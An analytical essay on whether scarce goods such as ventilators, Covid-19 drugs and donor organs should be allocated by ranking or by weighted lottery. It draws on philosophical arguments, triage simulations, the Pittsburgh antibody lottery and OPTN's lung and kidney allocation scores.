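Vredenburgh knows that most philosophers would give the good to whoever has the strongest claim, but she thinks their examples are misleading because each involves a single decision. She imagines a country with few donor kidneys and a kidney disease that isn't fatal, where every hospital gives priority to severe cases. A patient with moderate disease would benefit greatly from a transplant but knows that there will always be someone sicker. She thinks this patient has a serious complaint, which is easy to miss in examples about one dose of medicine.

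A supporter of ranking could answer that the patient with moderate disease should accept the rule, since anyone with severe disease would want it. Vredenburgh replies that the rule is partly arbitrary. A society could adopt different principles that are equally just, and it could put the same principles into practice through several acceptable sets of rules. Staff must also interpret vague terms in the rules, such as "severe". The patient with moderate disease might have come first under another equally good rule.

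She then asks which rule nobody could reasonably reject. People with weaker claims can object to having no chance under an arbitrary rule. People with stronger claims can object to an equal lottery, because they relied on the criteria the institution published. A weighted lottery partly answers both objections, so she thinks it is the fairest compromise.

This is a better argument for giving everyone some chance than for chances in exact proportion, since a lottery weighted by squared scores would also partly meet both complaints. Her argument also depends on every allocator using the same rule. She says that creditworthy people have a claim to a loan from some bank, not from a particular one. If one hospital put more weight on severity and another on waiting time, the moderate patient might have a chance without a lottery. Vredenburgh doubts that any society can offer enough variety to suit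 everyone, but variety among allocators could meet part of the complaint.

Her lottery also needs cutoffs, because the clinic has to decide where a claim of strength 2 ends and one of strength 3 begins. She answers that institutions often sort people into categories already, and that those categories help to determine what people's claims are. The better answer is that mistakes do less harm in her lottery. If the clinic wrongly scores Ben 2 instead of 3, his chance falls from 30% to 22%. If a cutoff alone decided the outcome, a mistake could reduce his chance from 100% to zero.

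Vredenburgh also considers people with very weak claims. If everyone who wants to play in an orchestra had a small chance of a job there, untrained players would soon outnumber trained ones. She replies that equality doesn't entitle everyone to a chance at every good, and that the bad results can justify excluding very weak claims. She treats fairness as one reason among others, which may outweigh efficiency when a city allocates kindergarten places, but not when someone must choose who goes on a dangerous mission.

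Castro (2024) explains in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* why errors in scoring don't give people the chance that a lottery would. Once a person's data are in the system, the output is fixed, so the person's chance is either zero or one. If the software wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants, that doesn't mean each of them had a 10% chance of refusal, because some were certain to be refused.

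### Why noisy scores don't move a maximizer

Uncertainty about scores alone doesn't give a maximizer a reason to draw lots. Suppose the earlier visit is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2 to Ana and is certainly worth 4 to Ben. Ben is the better choice half the time, but the clinic can't tell when. Giving Ana the earlier visit yields 5 on average, giving it to Ben yields 4, and tossing a coin yields 4.5 on average. Goldberg and colleagues prove more generally that if an allocator knows the probabilities, some choice without a lottery always gives the highest expected utility, because a lottery is worth only the average of its outcomes, as in Harsanyi's theory.

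Uncertainty can change who ranks first. If Ana's high score comes from an unreliable test, the clinic should move its estimate towards the average for patients like her, and Ben may overtake her. The clinic should then choose Ben rather than draw lots. Jain and colleagues suggest that when scores are uncertain, the benefit a lottery seems to give up may not exist. But if the estimates are well calibrated, a lottery does lower the expected benefit, even if the loss is as small as eight people in the Swiss test.

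Justifying a lottery requires a further premise. One, from Broome and Vredenburgh, is that the allocator owes claimants a chance. Systemic exclusion suggests another, which a maximizer could accept. If a person's first interview is worth much more than their fourth, spreading interviews among more people may do more good in total, and independent draws are a simple way to spread them.

Goldberg and colleagues assume that the allocator can give a range for each score but no probabilities, and wants the best result in the worst case. If Ana's and Ben's ranges overlap, either could have the stronger claim. If the allocator simply chooses Ana, the worst case is that Ben's claim was stronger. A coin toss picks the person with the stronger claim half the time, whichever of them it is. Their method, MERIT, extends this reasoning to many candidates and places. On simulated peer reviews modelled on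 real ones, it did about as well as existing methods on average and much better in the worst case.

This supports a partial lottery rather than a weighted one. With one slot, Ana and Ben each get a 50% chance if their score ranges overlap, and Ana gets the slot if they don't. A lottery weighted by scores of 5 and 3 would give her a 62.5% chance. The premise also fits research grants better than appointments, because a clinic can follow up its patients and learn how often its scores are wrong. But follow-up can't show how much a month of waiting should count. If any value from half a point to two points seems reasonable, Ana comes first at one end of that range and Ben at the other, while Cy is always last. A clinic that can't assign probabilities to these values has a reason to toss a coin between Ana and Ben.

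Fairness between groups can also justify using chance. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) show in *First-See-Then-Design* that a lender who cares only about its own expected utility should use a cutoff. They then add a planner who compares how well different groups do. On German credit data, when the planner objected to any gap between groups, randomized policies produced smaller gaps than cutoffs that gave the lender the same benefit. Closing the gap completely reduced the lender's benefit by more than a quarter of its maximum. But this reason to randomize doesn't determine what Ben is owed if he and Ana belong to the same group.

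Such gaps can arise even when two groups have equal needs. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) points out that when places are few, almost all of them may go to the group whose strongest cases are easier to identify. Suppose a clinic has 100 long-standing patients and 100 new ones, with ten urgent cases in each group. The records identify all ten among the long-standing patients but contain no information about the new ones, so each new patient has an estimated 10% chance of being urgent. If the clinic has ten slots, a ranking rule gives them all to long-standing patients.

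A lottery weighted by these estimates would give the new patients a combined 50% chance of the first slot, but a new patient who won it would have only a 10% chance of being urgent. The chance that the first slot goes to an urgent patient would fall from 100% to 55%. If a nurse could find the urgent cases by phoning the new patients, both a maximizer and a follower of Broome should want the nurse to call before anyone ranks the patients or draws lots.

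## Ventilators and scarce Covid-19 drugs

In the spring of 2020, hospitals in New York, Boston and other American cities prepared to decide who would go without a ventilator if the machines ran out. Most protocols for this decision rank patients by their chance of survival and draw lots to break ties. In the hospitals that researchers later studied, everyone who needed a ventilator got one. Researchers have therefore been able to use records of who survived with a ventilator to estimate how many people each rule would have saved.

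### How the protocols rank patients

Nearly all the protocols use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which European intensive-care specialists devised in 1994. Doctors score six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, nervous system and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means worse organ failure. Ventilator protocols put patients with lower scores first because they are more likely to survive, whereas most waiting lists put the sickest patients first.

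New York's 2015 guideline sorts patients into three tiers by score: up to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. Maryland's 2021 protocol has four bands and adds three points for anyone who will probably die of another illness within a year. Colorado's 2020 protocol combines four bands with a second score for other illnesses and age. All three use an equal lottery to break ties. Other protocols apply further tiebreakers before a lottery. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes eight strategies, including a Saskatchewan framework that breaks ties by pregnancy, then work in health care, then age group, and draws lots only if patients are still tied.

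SOFA predicts death moderately well. If one patient dies and another survives, the original score rates the one who died as sicker about 77% of the time. For SOFA-2, a 2025 update, the figure is about 79%, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. Protocols can also disagree about which patients should get the lowest priority. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same intensive-care admissions. One put 4.3% of them in the lowest priority group and the other put 8.9% there, and the two groups contained substantially different patients.

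### What ranking saves

Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, compared five ranking protocols with an equal lottery. They used the records of 3,707 admissions to hospitals around Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. Their main simulation had one bed for every two patients. It paired patients at random and gave each pair's bed to the patient the protocol ranked higher, choosing at random if they tied. They assumed that patients who got a bed lived or died as they had in reality, and that everyone else died. With a bed for everyone, 72.6% of patients survived.

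| Protocol | Patients who survived | Lives saved per 1,000 patients, compared with an equal lottery | Life-years saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 36.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Maryland | 37.1% | 8.5 | 423 |
| New York | 37.6% | 13.1 | 409 |
| SOFA alone | 38.0% | 16.6 | 842 |
| Colorado | 38.9% | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| Ten-year age bands | 39.2% | 29.1 | 3,419 |

Allocating by age band saved the most lives because survival fell steadily with age, from 93% among patients under 25 to 50% among those over 85. Herington and colleagues caution that the legal status of protocols that use age is uncertain.

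New York's protocol would have put 86% of patients in the top tier, because they had SOFA scores of 7 or less. In about three-quarters of random pairs, both patients would be in the same tier and the protocol would toss a coin. The protocol ranks patients, but in these hospitals it would have worked mostly as an equal lottery. Ranking by the exact SOFA score saved 3.5 more lives per thousand.

Comparing patients in pairs probably makes ranking look less useful than it is. A hospital that could compare all its patients at once would treat the youngest half, rather than the younger patient in each pair. Based on the survival rates for each age group, about 40.4% of patients would then survive, or 42 more per thousand than in an equal lottery. Real patients don't all arrive together, so the true gain may be between 29 and 42 per thousand.

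The gain also depends on how severe the shortage is. With nine beds for every ten patients, allocating by age band saved only about five more lives per thousand than the lottery did.

### What a weighted lottery would keep

Herington and colleagues did not simulate a weighted lottery. The estimates that follow are a separate calculation from their published results. Suppose the hospital gives the higher-ranked patient in each pair 2-to-1 odds (a two-thirds chance) and still tosses a coin for ties. Compared with an equal lottery, ranking raises the higher-ranked patient's chance from 1/2 to 1. The weighted lottery raises it only to 2/3, which is a third of that gain.

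With age bands, the weighted draw would save about 10 of the 29 extra lives per thousand that the ranking rule would save, so about 19 more people per thousand would die. With New York's tiers, it would save about 4 of the 13. In general, odds of *r* to 1 keep (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1) of the ranking rule's gain, so 3-to-1 odds keep half and 9-to-1 odds keep 80%.

The next table uses the ages of the Rochester patients to show what this would mean for a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, each paired with a random patient. About 90% of patients in the 30-year-old's age group survived with a ventilator, compared with about 60% in the 80-year-old's.

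| Rule, using age bands | 30-year-old gets a bed | 30-year-old survives | 80-year-old gets a bed | 80-year-old survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery | 50% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| 2-to-1 draw | 65% | 58% | 38% | 23% |
| Ranking rule | 94% | 85% | 14% | 8% |

Moving from ranking to the weighted draw raises the older patient's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points and lowers the younger patient's by about 26. Someone who only wants to maximize the total benefit would consider this a net loss. Someone who thinks the older patient is owed a real chance has to decide whether that patient's gain justifies the younger patient's loss.

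The choice of ranking can matter as much as the choice between ranking and drawing lots. A 2-to-1 draw based on age bands would save 9.7 lives per thousand, slightly more than Maryland's protocol saves without a weighted draw.

Odds of 2 to 1 are also steeper than survival rates alone would give. If chances were proportional to survival, the 30-year-old would have a 60% chance against the 80-year-old, and the draw would keep only a fifth of the gain from ranking. A follower of Broome might not use survival rates as weights at all, since both patients will die without the ventilator and may have equal claims to it, as Ann and Bonny did to the kidney. The hospital would then have to weigh the fairness of an equal lottery against 29 lives per thousand. Broome would save five people rather than one without a coin toss, so he could well favour ranking.

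### Race

Herington and colleagues found that age bands helped Black patients more than white patients in Rochester. Critics worry that triage scores do the opposite, because poverty and discrimination leave Black patients with worse health before they reach the hospital. Compared with the equal lottery, age bands saved about 102 more lives per thousand Black patients, 144 more per thousand Hispanic patients and 4 more per thousand white patients. The Black and Hispanic patients were younger, with average ages of 56 and 53, compared with 64 for white patients. The researchers suspect that the mix of patients at these hospitals also contributed.

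New York's protocol produced much more equal gains, of 16, 11 and 13.5 lives per thousand. Herington and colleagues say that choosing this protocol for the sake of equality would be levelling down, since many more Black and Hispanic patients would die and few more white patients would be saved. A 2-to-1 draw has the same drawback, because it keeps only a third of each group's gain. With age bands, the gains would fall to about 34, 48 and 1.5 lives per thousand, which would narrow the gaps between groups but save fewer lives in every group.

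In Boston, scores put Black patients at a disadvantage. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) studied 498 intensive-care patients whom staff had scored in case they needed to ration care. Of the Black patients, 15.2% were in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of the others. The researchers then modelled a severe shortage among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators. If only the highest priority group had kept their ventilators, an additional 44% of the Black patients would have died, compared with an additional 29% of the others.

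An equal lottery didn't solve this problem. In the severe shortage, when 140 patients went without, the score led to 76 extra deaths and the lottery to 88, a difference that could be due to chance. No racial group consistently did better in the lottery. When only 30 patients went without, the score led to 8 extra deaths and the lottery to 23. The figure of 23 looks too high, but even at the survival rate implied by the first lottery, which would give about 19, the score would still have led to far fewer deaths. The score was better at identifying the few patients least likely to survive than at distinguishing between patients in the large middle group, which supports a partial lottery.

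### Taking a ventilator back

New York's guideline gives each patient a ventilator for a trial period. Staff then score the patient again and may give the machine to someone else. Herington and colleagues left out this reassessment, but Walsh, Zhu and colleagues included it in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (2023). They used records from a New York City hospital system in spring 2020 and assumed that rationing would begin once patients were using 95% of the system's usual supply of 263 ventilators.

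The simulated crisis lasted 15 days and involved 674 patients. About 164 lost a ventilator or never got one, and in 94% of these cases staff took away a machine the patient was already using. In reality, 44% of the patients who went without a ventilator in the simulation survived, compared with about 35% of those who would have received the reallocated machines. This provides no evidence that reallocation would have saved lives, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

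The guideline's lowest tier was too broad. Nearly half of those who lost ventilators were long-stay patients with moderate or low scores that weren't improving enough, and 61% of them would otherwise have survived. The guideline put them in the same draw as patients who were close to death. Walsh and colleagues divided this tier into three according to the patient's latest score. More patients then lost ventilators (about 188), but only 25% of them would otherwise have survived. The number of potential survivors who lost ventilators fell from about 73 to 47.

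In May 2026, Walsh and colleagues published a framework that extends this method to eight strategies, including an equal lottery and first come, first served, but not a weighted lottery. They will report the survival results separately. They criticize simulations that treat patients as arriving all at once, and this criticism applies to the Rochester and Boston figures.

Their lottery holds a new draw every day among everyone who needs a ventilator. If the hospital always had machines for 90% of these patients, someone who needed one for 12 days, the median stay in the 2023 study, would have a 28% chance of winning every draw. Many patients would use a ventilator for a week and then die without it. A hospital that draws lots therefore has to decide whether a winner gets a day on the machine or a full course of treatment, and what to do about patients who arrive later.

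### The argument for weighted lotteries in the pandemic

Doctors considered weighted lotteries for ventilators before they used them for drugs. According to The New York Times' *Who Gets the Covid 19 Vaccine First*, Parag Pathak, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a physician named Truog that oversubscribed charter schools already allocated places this way. Hospitals had enough ventilators in the end, but remdesivir, an antiviral drug, ran short. Truog and a colleague, White, helped develop a weighted lottery for it. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model hospital policy for allocating scarce COVID meds* (2020) recommended either a weighted lottery or a system of reserves. Pennsylvania's *Example of Weighted Lottery Policy for Fair Allocation of Medications* gave better chances to essential workers and people from deprived areas.

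Suppose there is one dose of a vaccine, and Allie has a 60% chance of benefiting from it and Belinda 50%. In *Weighted Lotteries and the Allocation of Scarce Medications for Covid-19*, Jansen and Wall (2021) think Belinda should have some chance of getting the dose, though a smaller one than Allie's. Their ethical argument is stronger if Belinda's prospects are worse because the health system neglected her in the past, since always favouring the patient with better prospects would then add to that injustice.

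They also object to priority tiers with equal draws inside them. Such tiers overlook people with more than one ground for priority, like an essential worker who would also benefit unusually much. Finer tiers can account for these people but are open to Broome's objection to giving a slightly weaker claim no chance.

Instead, they imagine giving every eligible patient 10 marbles in an urn. Essential workers get 50 more. Patients with moderate prospects of benefit get 10 more, and those with high prospects get 20 more. Patients from a disadvantaged group get another 10, as do those who took part in research on the drug. An essential worker from a disadvantaged group with high prospects of benefit would have 90 marbles, nine times the minimum.

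Jansen and Wall argue that overlaps like this make the exact weights less important. If the hospital swapped the bonuses for essential work and disadvantage, a disadvantaged essential worker with low prospects would still have 70 marbles. Their argument holds for people in both groups, but an essential worker from a better-off background would drop from 60 marbles to 20.

Jansen and Wall accept that no set of weights is uniquely correct. They propose that a committee of clinicians, ethicists, patient advocates and community representatives set the weights openly, though they would rule out an equal lottery or extra marbles for people who can pay. This is a reasonable way to choose among defensible weights, but it doesn't show that a lottery is better than ranking patients by the same points, which a committee would also have to set.

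Their case against ranking is more convincing when patients' prospects are close. If chances of getting the dose were proportional to prospects, the draw between Allie and Belinda would lower the chance that the dose helps someone from 60% to about 55%. In another of their examples, a treatment has a 75% chance of working for Allie and 25% for Belinda. Giving Allie three times Belinda's chance of receiving it lowers the chance of success from 75% to 62.5%. They allow a hospital to give some patients absolute priority when any other outcome would be unacceptable, as with health workers it can't easily replace. A maximizer could ask why the same reasoning shouldn't give Allie absolute priority in the second example.

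### The Pittsburgh lottery

In December 2021, UPMC, a system of 35 hospitals based in Pittsburgh, learned that it would receive 450 courses of tixagevimab with cilgavimab. This antibody drug helped protect people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how UPMC allocated the drug.

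More than 200,000 patients might have qualified. A committee sorted them into three groups by how badly their immune systems were impaired, and entered only the 10,834 people in the worst-affected group in the first draw. UPMC therefore used a ranking rule to exclude about 95% of possible claimants and a weighted lottery to choose among the rest. The committee rejected first come, first served and doctors' referrals because neither would give everyone a meaningful chance. Staff found eligible patients by searching medical records, so nobody had to apply.

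Everyone in the draw had one entry, except for 1,800 people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who had two. A neighbourhood counted as disadvantaged if it scored at least 80 out of 100 on an index of poverty, housing, education and employment. The committee gave these people a second entry because they were more likely to catch Covid-19 and to belong to groups with high death rates. Those reasons support giving them extra weight, but they don't show that the weight should be exactly double.

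The 1,800 people held 3,600 of the 12,634 entries, or 28.5%, so they could expect about 128 of the 450 awards. They won 131, or 29.1%. In a simulated equal lottery, they won 16.6%, or about 75. Each of them had roughly a 7% chance of an award in the weighted lottery, compared with 3.6% for everyone else. In an equal lottery, everyone would have had a 4.2% chance. Reserving about 14% of the awards for the 1,800, and filling those places after the open ones, would have produced nearly the same shares as the weighted lottery.

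The draw worked as planned, but only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug in that round.

| What happened to the winners | All (450) | Disadvantaged areas (131) | Other areas (319) | Black (41) | White (402) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 27.8% | 27.5% | 27.9% | 7.3% | 29.4% |
| Declined | 40.2% | 39.7% | 40.4% | 43.9% | 40.3% |
| Could not be reached | 19.1% | 16.0% | 20.4% | 24.4% | 18.7% |
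| Turned out to be ineligible | 10.2% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 17.1% | 9.5% |
| Accepted at first but did not get the injection | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |

McCreary and colleagues suggest several reasons why so many people declined. The drug prevented illness rather than treating it, and it had only emergency authorization. The offer came in a phone call from the health system, not from the patient's own doctor. The drug was free, but some patients faced a charge for the injection, and many who refused mentioned money. Others were ineligible by the time staff called, for instance because they had Covid-19 or were in hospital.

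Lottery winners from disadvantaged neighbourhoods were as likely as other winners to receive the drug, so their double weight still affected who got it. About 2% of eligible people in these areas received the drug, compared with 1% elsewhere.

The result for Black patients was very different. Pennsylvania's guidelines didn't let hospitals consider race directly, but 45% of eligible Black patients lived in disadvantaged areas, compared with 14% of white patients, so the weights helped Black patients win 41 courses, compared with about 32 in the simulated equal lottery. Only three of those winners received the drug. Black patients made up 7.1% of the people in the draw but 2.4% of those treated, because Black winners were more likely than white winners to drop out at every stage. The numbers are small, but at that rate of uptake, winning nine more courses would mean less than one more treatment.

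This happened even though UPMC had opened 22 infusion centres, arranged transport for some patients and offered injections at home in one county. The draw needed only an online random number generator and two observers. An AI agent could run it just as easily, but a fair draw would do little for patients whom the agent couldn't reach or who couldn't afford the injection.

Losing the first draw also mattered less than being denied a ventilator would have, because new supplies arrived about every two weeks and UPMC held another draw each time. Everyone in the highest-risk group had received an offer by the time UPMC closed the lottery in February 2022, so for these patients it mainly determined how long they waited.

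### Whether the public would accept a draw

In *Lottery or Triage*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Half the respondents read that the clinic would draw names from a container. The others read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and choose those who would benefit most. Respondents rated how appropriate the method they had read about was, from 0 to 100.

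The lottery scored 37 on average, and the expert committee scored 61. The committee scored higher in every country, though in China, India and Uganda the difference could be due to chance. Support for the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile and 22 in France to 50 in the United States and 62 in India.

The survey compared an equal lottery with a committee that would act much like a ranking rule, and its wording may have favoured the committee. The wording implied that doctors could tell which 500 nurses would benefit most, which is doubtful. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that people might have preferred the committee by a smaller margin if they had known how uncertain such judgements are. The survey also didn't include a weighted lottery, which might appeal to people who dislike an equal lottery because it ignores need.

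Some of the resistance is to chance itself. In an earlier experiment that Thomas and colleagues describe, Dutch students considered two patients who needed the same hospital bed. Most said that the two were equally deserving, but only 17% chose to toss a coin. The rest picked one of the patients.

People may still accept losing a lottery more readily than losing to some priority groups. Thomas and colleagues cite research by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues on whether people passed over by a vaccine programme would accept a dose later. Refusal was 22% more likely after a lottery than when the researchers gave no reason for the decision. It was even more likely when the programme had given priority to high-risk people who lived with their families or in group housing, or to areas with more infections.

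## Organ allocation: ranking by points

Unlike ventilators, donated organs are always in short supply. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90,000 people in the United States wait for a deceased donor's kidney each year. For each donor, a computer ranks the eligible patients in a list called a match run, and staff offer the organ to the patients' hospitals in that order. Supporters of ranking can cite this system as proof that an allocator can weigh very different kinds of claim and still produce a single list.

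### How the lung score works

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the organ allocation rules under the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency. Since 2023, it has ranked lung transplant candidates by a composite allocation score of up to 100 points. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out new weights for the score, which took effect in May 2026.

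| Component | Maximum points before | Maximum points now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Short distance between the donor's and patient's hospitals | 10 | 15 |

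The points for urgency rise steeply as death approaches. If a model predicts that a patient will live for *d* of the next 365 days without a transplant, the patient gets 23.61 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24 points. Someone expected to live half the year gets only 3.9 points, and someone expected to live 73 days gets 11.9. Points for survival after a transplant rise linearly, by about one point for every 77 days.

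The other weights matter just as much. A child gets 18.89 points for age alone, as many as an adult would get for urgency if the model predicted they would live for about 24 days. No formula could determine how much age should count relative to urgency. Before OPTN adopted the score, Valapour simulated how different weights for urgency, survival and distance would affect deaths on the waiting list and after transplant, and presented the results to the lung committee. The committee still had to decide which of those results it wanted.

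### Two patients and one pair of lungs

Suppose a donor's lungs would suit both Rosa and Sam. The models predict that Rosa would live for half of the coming year without a transplant and for 70% of the five years after one. Sam would live for 80% and 86% of those periods. Rosa has blood type O, so she can accept lungs from fewer donors than Sam, who has type B. Her hospital is 900 nautical miles from the donor's, and Sam's is 100. Neither gets points for anything else.

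| Component | Rosa, old weights | Sam, old weights | Rosa, new weights | Sam, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 4.17 | 0.94 | 3.94 | 0.89 |
| Survival after transplant | 17.50 | 21.50 | 16.53 | 20.31 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 2.24 | 4.72 | 2.11 |
| Distance | 7.45 | 8.84 | 5.25 | 13.20 |
| Total | 34.1 | 33.5 | 30.4 | 36.5 |

Rosa would have come first under the old weights, but Sam comes first now. OPTN changed both the weight on distance and the scale that converts miles into points. The new weight alone would have put Sam first. On the old scale, he overtakes Rosa once distance counts for more than about 13.7% of the score, and at the new weight of 15% he leads by 0.2 points. On the new scale, points fall much faster between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, which increases his lead to 6.1 points. Over that range, every extra 100 miles lowers a patient's score by as much as losing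 116 days of expected survival would.

An agent that used OPTN's total scores as lottery weights would have lowered Rosa's chance only from 50% to 45%. But the totals are a poor measure of the patients' claims, because they also include points for a short flight and for expected survival. A short flight makes the organ easier to place but gives Sam no claim to it. Expected survival is a measure of benefit, which Broome keeps separate from claims. If only urgency and a hard-to-match blood type count, Rosa has 8.7 points and Sam 3.0, so a weighted lottery would give her a 74% chance.

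The ranking also depends on small differences in predicted survival. Rosa's original lead of 0.6 points represented 43 days of survival over five years, so if the model had overestimated her survival by more than that, Sam should have been ahead. The models use facts such as age, diagnosis, oxygen needs and how far a patient can walk in six minutes. Patients with the same records can live for very different lengths of time, though a maximizer would still act on the best available estimate.

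Predictions of the rules' effects can also be wrong. Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, recalls that transplants for patients with blood type O fell unexpectedly after the score began in 2023, because the simulations had underestimated the effect of dropping an older priority rule. OPTN gave these patients more points that September, but the new weights have now removed some of those points.

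*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early results for the score as a whole show higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list, although some patients remain at a disadvantage because of their biology or where they live.

### Kidneys still wait in line

Kidneys follow an older system. It ranks patients mostly by waiting time, according to Yu and colleagues, with adjustments for children, distance and patients whose antibodies rule out many donors. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* explains that the system has used circles of 250 nautical miles since March 2021 to share kidneys more widely.

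OPTN planned to give kidney patients a composite score as well. The plan was still at the committee-update stage when Temple (2025) invited comments on it in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*. One response, published in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), asked OPTN to examine whether small differences in score are meaningful, or whether it should sort patients into categories. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* says that development halted because staff so often departed from the existing order. In 2026 OPTN's board was working on that problem, and waiting time was still the main factor in kidney allocation.

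The older system counts waiting time, which helps patients who might otherwise never reach the top of the list. Vredenburgh's patient with moderate kidney disease would move up while waiting. The lung score gives no points for waiting, so someone with moderate lung disease could remain behind a succession of sicker arrivals.

### Does luck in the supply of organs replace a lottery?

Neither the lung formula nor the kidney factors that Yu and colleagues list include a deliberate random draw. Chance still affects who gets an organ, because nobody chooses when or where a donor dies. Harsanyi thought an artificial lottery was superfluous after a natural one. Organ allocation tests his view better than a clinic does, because here the natural lottery does give people chances of getting the good.

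Blood type and antibodies are the weakest substitutes for a draw because they give the same patient poor odds with every donor, whereas a lottery starts afresh each time. OPTN treats them as a disadvantage to correct. A lung patient whose antibodies rule out half of all donors gets 0.4 extra points, and one whose antibodies rule out 90% gets 3.0. These points would be unnecessary if biology already gave these patients a fair chance.

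The donor's location is a better candidate. If the donor had died near Rosa's hospital instead of Sam's, Rosa would have come first even though nothing about her had changed. By Spiekermann's test, OPTN could truthfully tell her that she might easily have won.

The new weights also let location decide more cases. Suppose half of donors die 100 miles from Rosa's hospital and 900 miles from Sam's, and for the other half the distances are reversed. Under the old weights, Rosa would come first every time. Under the new ones, each would come first half the time, as if OPTN tossed a coin. But if three in four donors died near Sam's hospital, Rosa's chance would be 25%, even though her total is higher than Sam's when distance is left out. The odds in this natural lottery depend on where donors and hospitals are, and match the strength of people's claims only by accident.

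Some patients can improve their odds by going to another hospital. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) describes Katherine Screws, whose hospital predicted a wait of about six months. She got an intestine three years after a car crash destroyed her own, and only because she learned how much hospitals differ in the organs they accept. She flew across the country to join another hospital's list and had a transplant within weeks. For kidneys, a researcher told Neergaard, patients at one hospital can get a transplant about 16 times as fast as patients at another. Patients who can't travel, or don't know to ask, have worse odds for reasons unrelated to need.

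### When staff skip the list

Organ procurement organizations, the regional bodies that recover organs and offer them to hospitals, are supposed to offer organs to patients in the order set by the match run. In an out-of-sequence allocation, they pass over patients who are next in line. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* reports that about one in 45 transplanted organs was allocated out of sequence in 2018, and nearly one in five by 2024. A New York Times investigation carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) describes a kidney going to a man 3,557 places further down the list.

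The rate has since fallen. In HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, the median organization allocated 15.5% of its organs out of sequence from December 2024 to November 2025. The median was 18.5% for kidneys, 16.1% for livers, 10.7% for lungs and 4.9% for hearts. According to OPTN (2026), early data presented to the board in April 2026 showed a drop since 2025, which suggested that closer oversight was working.

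Time pressure explains part of the problem. An organ deteriorates while hospitals decline it, and about one donated organ in five goes unused, usually because nobody finds a recipient in time. *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy* found that after kidney sharing widened in 2021, the typical time a kidney spent in cold storage rose from 17 to 19.6 hours, and the share placed out of sequence or by a similar fast route rose from 1.5% to 13%. Staff who fear losing a kidney may call a hospital they expect to accept it. That hospital can give the kidney to any of its patients, whatever their place on the list.

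But staff now leave the list very early. Yu and colleagues found that among kidneys placed out of order, the first skipped patient was typically number 466 on the list in 2020 and number 29 in 2024. To see whether these kidneys were really hard to place, they looked at 4,313 donors with one kidney placed in order and the other out of order.

| Recipients | Kidney placed in order | Other kidney from the same donor |
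|---|---|---|
| Median place on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median years on dialysis, for those who had started it | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Median hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |

Recipients and their kidneys survived about equally well in both groups. Yu and colleagues conclude that neither kidney quality nor timing seemed to explain the decision to depart from the list order. The comparison is imperfect because 58% of the kidneys placed out of order were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant. The study also can't show how many of these kidneys would have gone unused if staff had kept to the list. Even so, the people who received kidneys out of order had typically spent less time on dialysis and were more likely to have private insurance. A lottery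 among everyone on the list would not have favoured them.

OPTN raised the weight on distance for lungs mainly to get staff to follow the list's order, by reducing travel and the number of hospitals near the top of the list. Its board acted through an emergency procedure, and the change lapses after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently. The lung committee had opposed it unanimously, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation. Critics who commented on the policy wanted OPTN to enforce the existing order first. Out-of-sequence allocation was already falling before the new weights took effect, which gives the critics some support.

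According to the January minutes from OPTN (2026), the board has also discussed saving time by having several hospitals consider a hard-to-place organ at once. The organ would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted it.

### A draw among close scores

Two lung patients might have identical medical records but be at hospitals 500 and 540 nautical miles from the donor. The nearer patient scores 0.6 points more and is certain to come first, even though their claims are equal and the flying times differ by only a few minutes. OPTN could instead hold a lottery among everyone within one point of the top score, with chances proportional to the points that reflect claims. These two patients would then have equal chances.

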